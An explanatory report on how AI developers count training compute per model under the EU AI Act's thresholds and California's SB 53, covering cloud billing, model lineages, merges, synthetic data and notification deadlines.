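# Assigning rented computing power to one AI model under EU and US training-compute rules

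## What a cloud account pays for and what the law counts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. Legislators in the European Union and the United States use it to identify models whose makers have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set thresholds that apply to a single model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

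Developers, the organisations that train models, pay for computing power in different units from those the law counts. Some of the largest developers mainly use capacity rented from other companies, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. The cloud provider rents out accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) on which AI models run, and itemises its charges by customer, type of machine and hour. These charges need not correspond to individual models, because one account may cover hundreds of small experiments, two abandoned training runs, the final training of three models and the answers those models give to customers.

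Published accounts are hardly more detailed. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of it went to serving customers. That separates research from sales but doesn't show how much went to any one Claude model, and neither would dividing the research share by the number of models released.

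Some of the confusion arises because "compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of computation used in training, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. Cloud customers pay for time on hardware, while the legal thresholds count the operations used in training.

### Units and records

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the size of a computation is the number of FLOP it takes. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a language model with 405 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training it on a single example of 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, by the arithmetic in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Llama 3.1's pre-training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

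A GPU-hour is one accelerator allocated to a customer for one hour, whether busy or idle. A thousand accelerators held for a day count as 24,000 GPU-hours, even if a fault stops the work at noon.

Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires knowing utilisation, the share of an accelerator's peak speed that a workload achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% utilisation, because chips wait for data to move through memory and for calculations that have to happen in sequence. Two developers who pay the same amount for the same chips could therefore differ threefold in the number of operations they perform.

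A job is one scheduled workload on a cluster, with a start, an end and a set of accelerators. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their workloads and publish the totals. Its sample log entry lists 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, equivalent to a thousand accelerators running for four days, under one employee's name, with a training script and a dataset attached.

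A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. If a machine fails, the run can resume from a checkpoint, such as the file written after step 100,000. The lineage of a released model is the chain or graph of checkpoints that led to it. If a developer turns one pre-trained checkpoint into both a chat model and a coding model, the two lineages are the same up to that checkpoint and differ after it.

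### How a developer makes a model

Researchers start by training small models for hours or days to compare data mixtures, designs and settings, and to check whether a result at one size predicts the result at a larger one. In an ablation, they change one ingredient of training to measure its effect. These experiments update weights, but only those of models that nobody will release. Erben and colleagues say that experimental branches consume significant computing resources.

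The next stage is the large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large body of data. The model reads text and predicts each next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Each step has a forward pass, which produces the predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computation. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1, and leading runs usually last two to four months. The resulting model predicts text well but works poorly as an assistant.

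Continued pretraining updates the weights of an existing checkpoint by repeating the pretraining procedure on a large amount of new data, such as more recent text, another language or very long documents. It may begin a day or a year after the first run ends, and another firm may have published the starting checkpoint.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. This changes the weights again but has usually taken a modest amount of compute. For Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues made what they call an educated guess of 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the pre-training figure.

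Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it mixes two kinds of work. The model first generates rollouts, which are answers or sequences of actions. A program or another model scores them, and a training step then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Only the training step changes the model's weights, but without rollouts it would have nothing to learn from. A log can easily put rollouts and training in separate categories. Inference means running a model to get outputs from it, and Dean and Larsen put rollouts under "internal inference", alongside evaluations and the coding agents that staff use. Anyone who searched such a log only for training jobs would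 miss the rollouts.

Other models generate some of the training data, called synthetic data, which may be used in pre-training or any later stage. Generating this data doesn't itself change the new model's weights, which are affected when a later job trains on it.

In evaluation, the developer tests a checkpoint for skill or safety, both during training and before release. Evaluation does not update the model's weights, but the developer may use the results to choose which checkpoint to continue with.

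After release, the model answers customers, again without any change to its weights, but some of the output can be used in later training. In a hypothetical breakdown of one company's computing, Dean and Larsen assign 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer work whose output is reused this way, and 7% to idle capacity. The developer also continues to fine-tune the released checkpoint and apply reinforcement learning to it, then releases the result under the old name or a new one. Erben and colleagues cite OpenAI's frequent updates as a case where it has become hard to tell a new model from a modified version.

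The legal count does not exactly match the division between jobs that update weights and jobs that only generate data or test a model. A recital of the AI Act, for example, lists generating synthetic data among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment.

### Why legislators chose training compute

The case for using training compute as the measure is mostly practical. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that it is quantifiable and measurable early, and that outsiders can verify it. The correlation is best documented for pre-training. Across 231 language models cited in the Joint Research Centre study, larger runs were associated with lower loss, which measures error in predicting the next token. Erben and colleagues add that compute tracks cost, so a threshold mainly affects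 well-funded organisations.

A developer has to reserve chips and plan the run before training starts, so it can estimate the training compute before there is a model to test. The AI Act relies on this early estimate. According to the European Commission, a developer must notify it within two weeks once it becomes known that a model will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know this one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins.

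The alternative measures also have problems. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* considers the number of users, the money spent and a model's "demonstrated impact", and objects that all of them correlate less with performance than compute does. Many can also be measured only after deployment. The article defends compute thresholds as a filter that regulators can use to choose which models to evaluate, with the evaluation then determining whether a model is dangerous. A filter can tolerate a fairly loose correlation between compute and performance, though that correlation has become looser.

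### The weakening link

According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. More pre-training fairly reliably produced a more capable model, but reinforcement learning for reasoning changed this. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which received additional reasoning training and thinks for longer before it answers. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as the original pre-training. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, so both the pairing and the compute estimate are Epoch AI's best guesses. Some unknown part of the gain also came from the longer thinking.

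Developers' own data now support the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Kaplan's figures, reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The test conditions varied, so a gap of three points may mean little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the industry's pace of improvement to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were becoming more common. The timing alone does not show that they caused the faster improvement.

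Better methods also weaken the link between training compute and capability, because they achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records. Anthropic proposed in June that legislators cut the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level, according to the Taiwanese daily 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

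Attribution matters more as the later stages of training grow. Suppose a pre-training run took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the later stages add 5%, the total is 8.4 × 10²⁴, and the model stays under the EU threshold however one counts rollouts or synthetic data. If they add 50%, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and the model's legal status may depend on how someone classified a few thousand jobs. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and thought it could soon make up most of the total.

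Anthropic's statement of "under 10²⁶" left readers unsure whether the figure covered only pre-training. A clarification on the social network X established that it also included reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

### Three questions for any attribution

A product's name does not determine which checkpoints count as one model. In the example of the chat model and the coding model with a shared trunk, somebody has to decide whether the large pre-training run counts toward one model's total or both. Every update raises the same question, because the new version may be a further stage of the old model or a separate model.

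After identifying the training runs that led to the released model's weights, a developer still has to decide which other work to count. Ablations, failed runs, rollouts, synthetic data generation and evaluations all use computing power but leave no weights in the released model. Whether they count depends on the rule, and the EU and US rules differ enough that one developer may need two totals for one model.

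Even a careful log can fail to show which checkpoint or activity a job served. Dean and Larsen's scheme asks for much more than a bill contains: owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. It also has a field for the model, but companies would fill it in only for inference and monitoring, not for research and development. That gap does no harm to the scheme's purpose, which is to show how a company divides its computing between kinds of work, but it is a problem for attributing computing to one model. One of the sample research entries lists an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments. The job could have tested a finished model, produced rollouts for one still in training, or checked that the environments worked, and the amount counted toward a model's total could differ in each case.

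## The counting rules in the EU and the United States

A developer that offers a model in both the EU and California has three compute thresholds to check, and the rules for what work counts toward them differ. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, normally regards a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as "general-purpose". The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable, which puts it in the class "with systemic risk". California's SB 53 sets the third threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

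### The two EU thresholds

The AI Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. *Article 51*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, gives the wording as consolidated to 27 July 2026. Under Article 51(2), the presumption applies when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The article doesn't define "cumulative".

A recital in the preamble gives part of a definition. Recitals explain the purpose of EU legislation and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties of their own. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* includes in the cumulative amount any work before deployment that is meant to make the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A developer that added up only the compute from its training jobs could therefore undercount the total.

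The 10²³ threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the Act. The Act itself doesn't contain the number. A model meets the test if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. The Commission chose the number to fit another recital, which treats models with at least a billion parameters (essentially, weights) and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. It calculated the training compute of eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters and got results from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

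This test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below 10²³ FLOP. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

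The 10²⁵ presumption is binding law, but the 10²³ test and the detailed counting rules come from guidelines that don't bind developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer may therefore depart from the Commission's method, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own reading.

No technical standard offers an alternative yet. If the EU adopted a harmonised standard for these models, a developer that followed it would be presumed to comply. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's researchers update.

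### Two meanings of "training compute"

The annex to the guidelines defines "training compute" for ordinary general-purpose models as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", meaning the passes through the data that change the weights. For the most capable models, those with systemic risk, the term means the cumulative amount, which can also include work that improved a model without updating its weights.

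Suppose a small developer uses 8 × 10²² FLOP for weight updates, and another model uses 4 × 10²² FLOP to privately generate the data for this training. The total is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but only the updates count toward the 10²³ threshold, so the model stays below it. If a larger developer does the same at a hundred times the scale, with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for updates and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for data generation, both count toward the 10²⁵ threshold, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds it.

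The annex applies the cumulative meaning to models with systemic risk and also "for the purpose of assessing whether" a model belongs in that class, so a developer doesn't need to classify its model before choosing a count. Anyone testing a model against 10²⁵ therefore uses the wider count. A developer whose training logs show 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of weight updates still has to find out what other computation contributed.

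The distinction also matters to firms that modify other developers' models, because the Commission compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original.

As a general rule, the cumulative count includes "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission declined to write a complete list of what to include, saying that training methods are too varied and change too quickly. It gives examples of work that developers can leave out, such as evaluations, but warns that these examples may also change.

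Erben and colleagues, whose study came from the pool of experts that advised on the guidelines, had similarly recommended including computation by default and allowing specific exclusions under clear criteria. Their default was narrower, covering only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models. Much of their advice relied on limited data and informal conversations with company staff, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only maker of reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They thought they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

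The recital and the guidelines don't match perfectly. The recital's test is whether the developer intended an activity to enhance the model, while the guidelines' test is whether the computation contributed to the model's capabilities. A failed attempt to produce useful synthetic data might count under a literal reading of the recital, but under the guidelines a developer that discards the results can leave it out.

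The recital and the guidelines also differ on timing. The recital refers to work before deployment, while the Commission tells developers in its guidelines to monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle, which it considers to continue after release. If a developer keeps training a model after launch, the Commission is likely to count the extra compute, though the developer could argue that the recital ends the count at launch. The texts could be reconciled by treating the release of each updated version as a new deployment, but this isn't explicit in either.

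### Estimating before the run and monitoring afterwards

Developers have two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold or it becomes known that it will. Under the guidelines, the two weeks start early because the Commission expects developers to estimate the cumulative total before starting the large pre-training run.

For example, a developer might settle its plans on 3 March to start pre-training in April, with a forecast total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It should notify the Commission by 17 March, before the run has produced any logs.

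If the forecast is below the threshold, the developer must keep comparing its actual and expected compute with 10²⁵. A March forecast of 7 × 10²⁴ might hold until August, when the research team decides to do much more reinforcement learning, which raises the expected total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The two weeks then run from August, even if the model won't pass 10²⁵ until October.

How sure a developer has to be is less clear. Under the guidelines, it may have to notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, which falls well short of certainty. Erben and colleagues proposed tying notification to when a developer commits resources to pre-training, and asked for more clarity on what counts as reasonable certainty. The difficult cases are forecasts such as 9 × 10²⁴ from a developer that hasn't yet decided how much post-training to do. Waiting for a firm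 plan would be risky, because the Commission could later argue that the developer could already have foreseen meeting the threshold.

Developers have to state the total in the notification to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how they estimated it. The Commission nevertheless accepts a 30% margin of error in the calculation. Developers submit the notification through EU SEND, a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a developer doesn't notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the company. The maximum fine for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

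A developer whose total exceeds 10²⁵ can still argue in its notification that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, using evidence such as benchmark scores. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will also look at how far the total exceeds the threshold, so a developer has reason to calculate carefully even when its model is plainly over. A figure of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would support its argument better than 6 × 10²⁵.

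A cloud bill is of little help in counting a model's training compute. The developer must base the first estimate on the training plan, because the provider has not yet charged for the run. The developer must then keep a running total for each model that includes work still to come, but an invoice covers only past use.

### Which EU texts are current

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which Mätzler based on his work as a lawyer for such companies, reports that developers of models with systemic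 risk received additional questions. Mätzler infers that the office now expects developers to have already checked their models against the criteria.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify how the law works in practice and postpone some deadlines. It kept the Article 51 threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

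The European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives two other dates, 18 July 2026 in its introduction and 28 April 2026 further down. The July 2026 date looks like a one-year error. The April date could be that of a revised web page, although this is a guess. The update describes the same 10²³ test as the 2025 text and doesn't mention any change to how developers count compute.

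There is thus no sign of a new annex, but the Commission has said it will review the guidelines as needed, so a developer should download them again before relying on an exclusion. The paragraph numbers also need checking, because several cross-references in the 2025 text are three too low. For example, the text points to paragraph 115 for the definition of training compute, which is in paragraph 118.

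### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws). A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

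Under the statute, the total "shall include" the computing for the original training run. It also covers later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material changes that the developer makes to a preceding foundation model. The developer therefore cannot stop counting at the end of pre-training. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP followed by 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning produces a frontier model.

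The list doesn't include synthetic data, failed runs or ablations, and it's unclear from the statute whether the list is complete. Lawyers often read "shall include" as setting a minimum, in which case other work could also count.

Synthetic data is the least settled of the three. A developer could argue that generating text is preparation for a training run, much like collecting web pages, and so isn't computing "for" the run. The counter-argument is that the main definition concerns the computing power used to train the model. If a model learned mainly from text that another model wrote for it, the computation that produced the text was arguably part of its training.

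A failed run that contributed nothing to the final model probably does not count, because the phrase "original training run" is singular and seems to refer to the run that produced the model. The case for counting ablations is even weaker, because an ablation trains a different model that nobody releases.

California's statute, SB 53, has no counterpart to the Commission's annex. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, but the law doesn't require it to decide how developers should count compute. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering items such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their risk assessments. Neither group has to report total training compute, so each developer decides for itself whether a model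 is above 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders may never see the figure.

California's definition of a frontier developer covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to reach the threshold. This calls for some planning, because a company can fall under the law while its model is still far below 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU, California sets no deadline for notifying anyone of this.

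The types of operation counted also differ slightly. California's SB 53 expressly includes integer operations, which use whole numbers, as well as floating-point ones. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, and the Commission's guidelines count these equally at any numerical precision. The difference is small for a model trained in the usual floating-point formats, but it could matter if a developer did much of the arithmetic in an integer format.

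### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different definition. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Summaries of the 2025 bill are therefore a poor guide to New York's current requirements, and developers should use the definition in the statute as amended in 2026.

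President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, wording that SB 53 later used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, so any binding compute threshold for developers in the United States comes from state law.

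### A model close to 10²⁶

The differences between the definitions matter most when a model's compute is near a threshold. The table shows four kinds of work that went into a hypothetical model. The synthetic data is private, and the researchers learned from the ablations which design to use.

| Work | FLOP | EU cumulative count | SB 53's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | included | included |
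| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | included | included |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | included | not mentioned |
| Ablations | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | excluded | not mentioned |
| **Total of included work** | | **1.05 × 10²⁶** | **9.0 × 10²⁵** |

In the EU, the model is at about ten times the threshold, and no reasonable change to the count would alter its status. In California, the result depends on whether the computing used for the synthetic data counts, which the statute leaves open. If only the listed work counts, the total is 9.0 × 10²⁵ and the model isn't a frontier model. Adding the synthetic data brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the developer has to publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

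Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations suggests that such cases could be common. The figure includes post-training, as SB 53 requires, but Anthropic's clarification didn't establish whether it includes the operations used to generate synthetic data. Those operations could decide whether SB 53 applies to a model at 9 × 10²⁵, but would hardly matter for one at 3 × 10²⁵.

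Knowing that a model's total is "under 10²⁶" also does not establish whether it is below the EU threshold, because the total could be 8 × 10²⁴, which is below that threshold, or 8 × 10²⁵, which is far above it. A company could correctly tell Californian officials that a model is below their threshold while notifying the Commission that the same model is presumed to have systemic risk.

Kaplan's statement also raises a problem for California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The legislature says in the opening findings of SB 53 that it wants to alert the public to risks from the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies. But a model can now set records with fewer operations than that, and the transparency report and incident rules for frontier models wouldn't cover it.

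### Pressure to move the thresholds

Recital 111 describes the EU's figure as an "initial threshold" that is expected to change with technology. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure that adjusts details of a law without a full new legislative process.

Critics think that point has arrived. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ in the following months, and the Commission had not committed to changing the figure. But the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of an internal Commission note, lists a review of the compute threshold among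 that year's priorities.

The argument for a higher threshold is that the Act's presumption is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, a standard the Commission accepts changes over time. Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If several dozen models are above 10²⁵, that threshold no longer singles out the most advanced, and regulators will spend time on models well behind them.

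However, the Act's own reasons for adjusting the threshold could justify lowering it as well as raising it. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper, so more companies can afford 10²⁵ of them, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. Erben and colleagues avoid the problem by not trying to track a fixed level, but a model can fall behind its rivals without becoming less dangerous.

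Kaplan's figures make a large increase in the threshold look risky, even under their approach. If the EU adopted California's threshold of 10²⁶, most of the 2026 Claude models would fall outside the presumption by Anthropic's count, including some of the world's strongest models. The EU's broader counting rules might bring a few back under it.

The Commission could designate the others individually, because the Act lets it designate a model for its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. It would then rely more on a procedure it has put off developing. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had "de-prioritized" further rules on the criteria for designation. A smaller increase, or one paired with a capability test, would leave fewer models to individual decisions. Frequent changes would also cause problems for developers,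 who plan large runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply when a run ends.

California's procedure is slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department reports to the legislature and can't change the compute threshold itself.

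In June, Anthropic proposed cutting the threshold for large developers by a factor of ten. Applied to California's law, this would lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, while others are pressing the EU to raise its own. With such changes, a developer whose model falls between those figures could gain duties in California or lose them in the EU without further training.

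## Which checkpoints belong to one model

A developer can find the training behind a released model by working backwards from the released weights. The job that wrote them usually started from an earlier checkpoint, called the parent. The developer then looks up the job that wrote the parent, and continues until it reaches a random initialisation, the random numbers that fill a new model's weights before training begins.

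When tracing a model's history, the developer should mark every merge, branch and change of developer. A merge combines the weights of two or more parent checkpoints, and each parent needs its own trace. A branch is a checkpoint from which several later models descend, so the same training run appears in several histories. A change of developer means that another organisation did the earlier training, which affects who is responsible for the model and can make the compute figures harder to find.

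### A small lineage

Suppose a developer pretrains a model named Base, fine-tunes one copy to make Chat, and continues pretraining another copy on software to make Code. Chat and Code are siblings because both descend from Base. The developer then averages their weights, trains the result a little more, and releases it as Duo.

The trace from Duo goes back through the final training job to the merge, where it splits into one path through Chat and another through Code. The paths meet again at Base, which started from random numbers. The table lists the jobs in each model's trace.

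| Job | FLOP | Chat | Code | Duo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training Base | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | yes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning Chat | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | yes | no | yes |
| Continued pretraining of Code | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | no | yes | yes |
| Averaging the weights | negligible | no | no | yes |
| Final training of Duo | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | no | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **7.0 × 10²⁴** | **7.5 × 10²⁴** | **8.7 × 10²⁴** |

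Adding Chat's total to Code's would count Base twice and put Duo at 1.47 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Counting each job once gives 8.7 × 10²⁴, which is under it. Adding up jobs is therefore safer than adding up the totals of earlier models.

Different parts of one model can also have different ancestors. A model that reads images might combine a language model, an image encoder from an older project and a small connecting layer trained from random numbers. Each part has to be traced separately. The released file may also be a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Quantisation changes the numbers in the file but adds hardly any compute, and the full-precision checkpoint is still the parent.

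A trace of weights doesn't capture everything that shaped a model. In distillation, for example, the student model's weights don't descend from the teacher's, so the developer has to record that link separately. The trace also omits abandoned branches, because no released weights descend from them.

### The Commission's broad notion of a model

The lineage shows how checkpoints are related, but a developer also needs to know where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission's guidelines define a model broadly, on the grounds that distillation, quantisation and merging make models difficult to separate. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. Anything the same developer, or a contractor acting on its behalf, does downstream of that run belongs to the same model, before or after release.

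Base, Chat, Code and Duo are therefore one model in the Commission's sense. Throughout the model's lifecycle, the developer has to keep its technical documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

The Commission had considered a narrower notion. In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed that a developer's own modification could create a "distinct model" if it used at least a third of the compute threshold for the relevant class. A smaller modification would have produced only a new version of the same model. The AI Office was then proposing 10²² FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models, so a modification would have needed about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to create a distinct model for the ordinary duties. For the systemic-risk duties, it would have needed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

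That proposal would have split lineages very finely. Code's continued pretraining used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have made it a distinct model for documentation but only a version for risk assessment. Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 used an estimated 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have been more than a hundred times the lower threshold.

The final text dropped the rule for a developer's own modifications. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two documents by the law firm Orrick, concludes that later work by the original developer never creates a new model. *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, is more careful. It notes that the one-third test no longer appears to apply to original developers, but that a new large pre-training run would still start a new model. This exception follows from the Commission's definition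 of the lifecycle.

The change also affects deadlines. Clifford Chance thinks the lifecycle concept supports an argument that a developer can modify models released before August 2025 and still have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The guidelines support this argument more than the firm mentions, since the Commission writes that the transitional rule covers these models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A developer that keeps updating an old base model could therefore have two years longer to comply than a competitor that trains a new one from scratch.

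### Siblings and the total

Developers have to count the compute that contributed to "the model's capabilities". Under the broad notion, the model is the whole family, so a developer that only wants a figure for Chat might also have to count the compute used to train Code.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then makes ten specialised models from it with another 3 × 10²³ FLOP each. Including the base model's training, each specialised model took 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the family as a whole exceeds the threshold at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

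The guidelines give some support to the family total, because they tie the monitoring of compute to the model's entire lifecycle. But the threshold exists to identify models with unusually strong capabilities, and no single set of weights benefits from all ten specialisations. For example, training one checkpoint on German case law does not improve another that reads X-rays.

Counting compute along each release's lineage seems to fit the threshold's purpose better. The guidelines don't settle this, so a developer should also calculate the family total. If the two figures fall on different sides of 10²⁵, it would be sensible to ask the AI Office which applies before the two-week notification period starts.

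### Continued pretraining over several years

Some developers may keep training one set of weights for years. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain a model in 2024, adds 3 × 10²⁴ of continued pretraining in 2025 and plans another 4 × 10²⁴ for 2026. Erben and colleagues warned that such continuous training makes the idea of a discrete "training run" increasingly ambiguous.

The 2026 stage starts a new model only if it is a new large pre-training run. Continued pretraining can use a lot of data and improve general capabilities, but the Commission means a "foundational" run, and a stage that begins with a working model hardly fits that description. This argument weakens as the new stage grows. If the developer used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, ten times the original run, the result would be hard to describe as an update.

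The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP whether all the stages belong to one model or the 2026 stage starts a new one. If they belong to one model, the earlier compute is part of its lifecycle. If the 2026 stage starts a new model, the developer still has to count the compute behind the weights it started from. Either way, the developer has to notify the Commission once it can foresee that the 2026 stage will take the model over the threshold. The distinction does affect whether the developer needs new documentation, and whether a model first released before August 2025 keeps its later deadline.

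### Merged and reused weights

In the annex to the guidelines, the Commission expects developers who merge or average weights, or initialise a model with existing ones, to include the compute that trained those weights in the new model's total. Two independently trained models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each are below the EU threshold, but a model made by merging them has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

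Adding up the compute of merged branches may overstate what the merged model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that merging brings diminishing returns, so capability doesn't rise in proportion to compute. They also worry that counting rules could discourage useful methods, and note that some developers already merge parallel training branches as standard practice. They still recommend adding the unique compute of each branch and counting a shared base once.

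The count-once rule follows fairly clearly from the Act's phrase "amount of computation used", because the computer performed Base's operations only once, though the annex doesn't state the rule explicitly. The same reasoning applies to checkpoints from a single run. If a developer averages the checkpoints saved at 80%, 90% and 100% of pre-training, the total is the compute for the whole run, not 270% of it.

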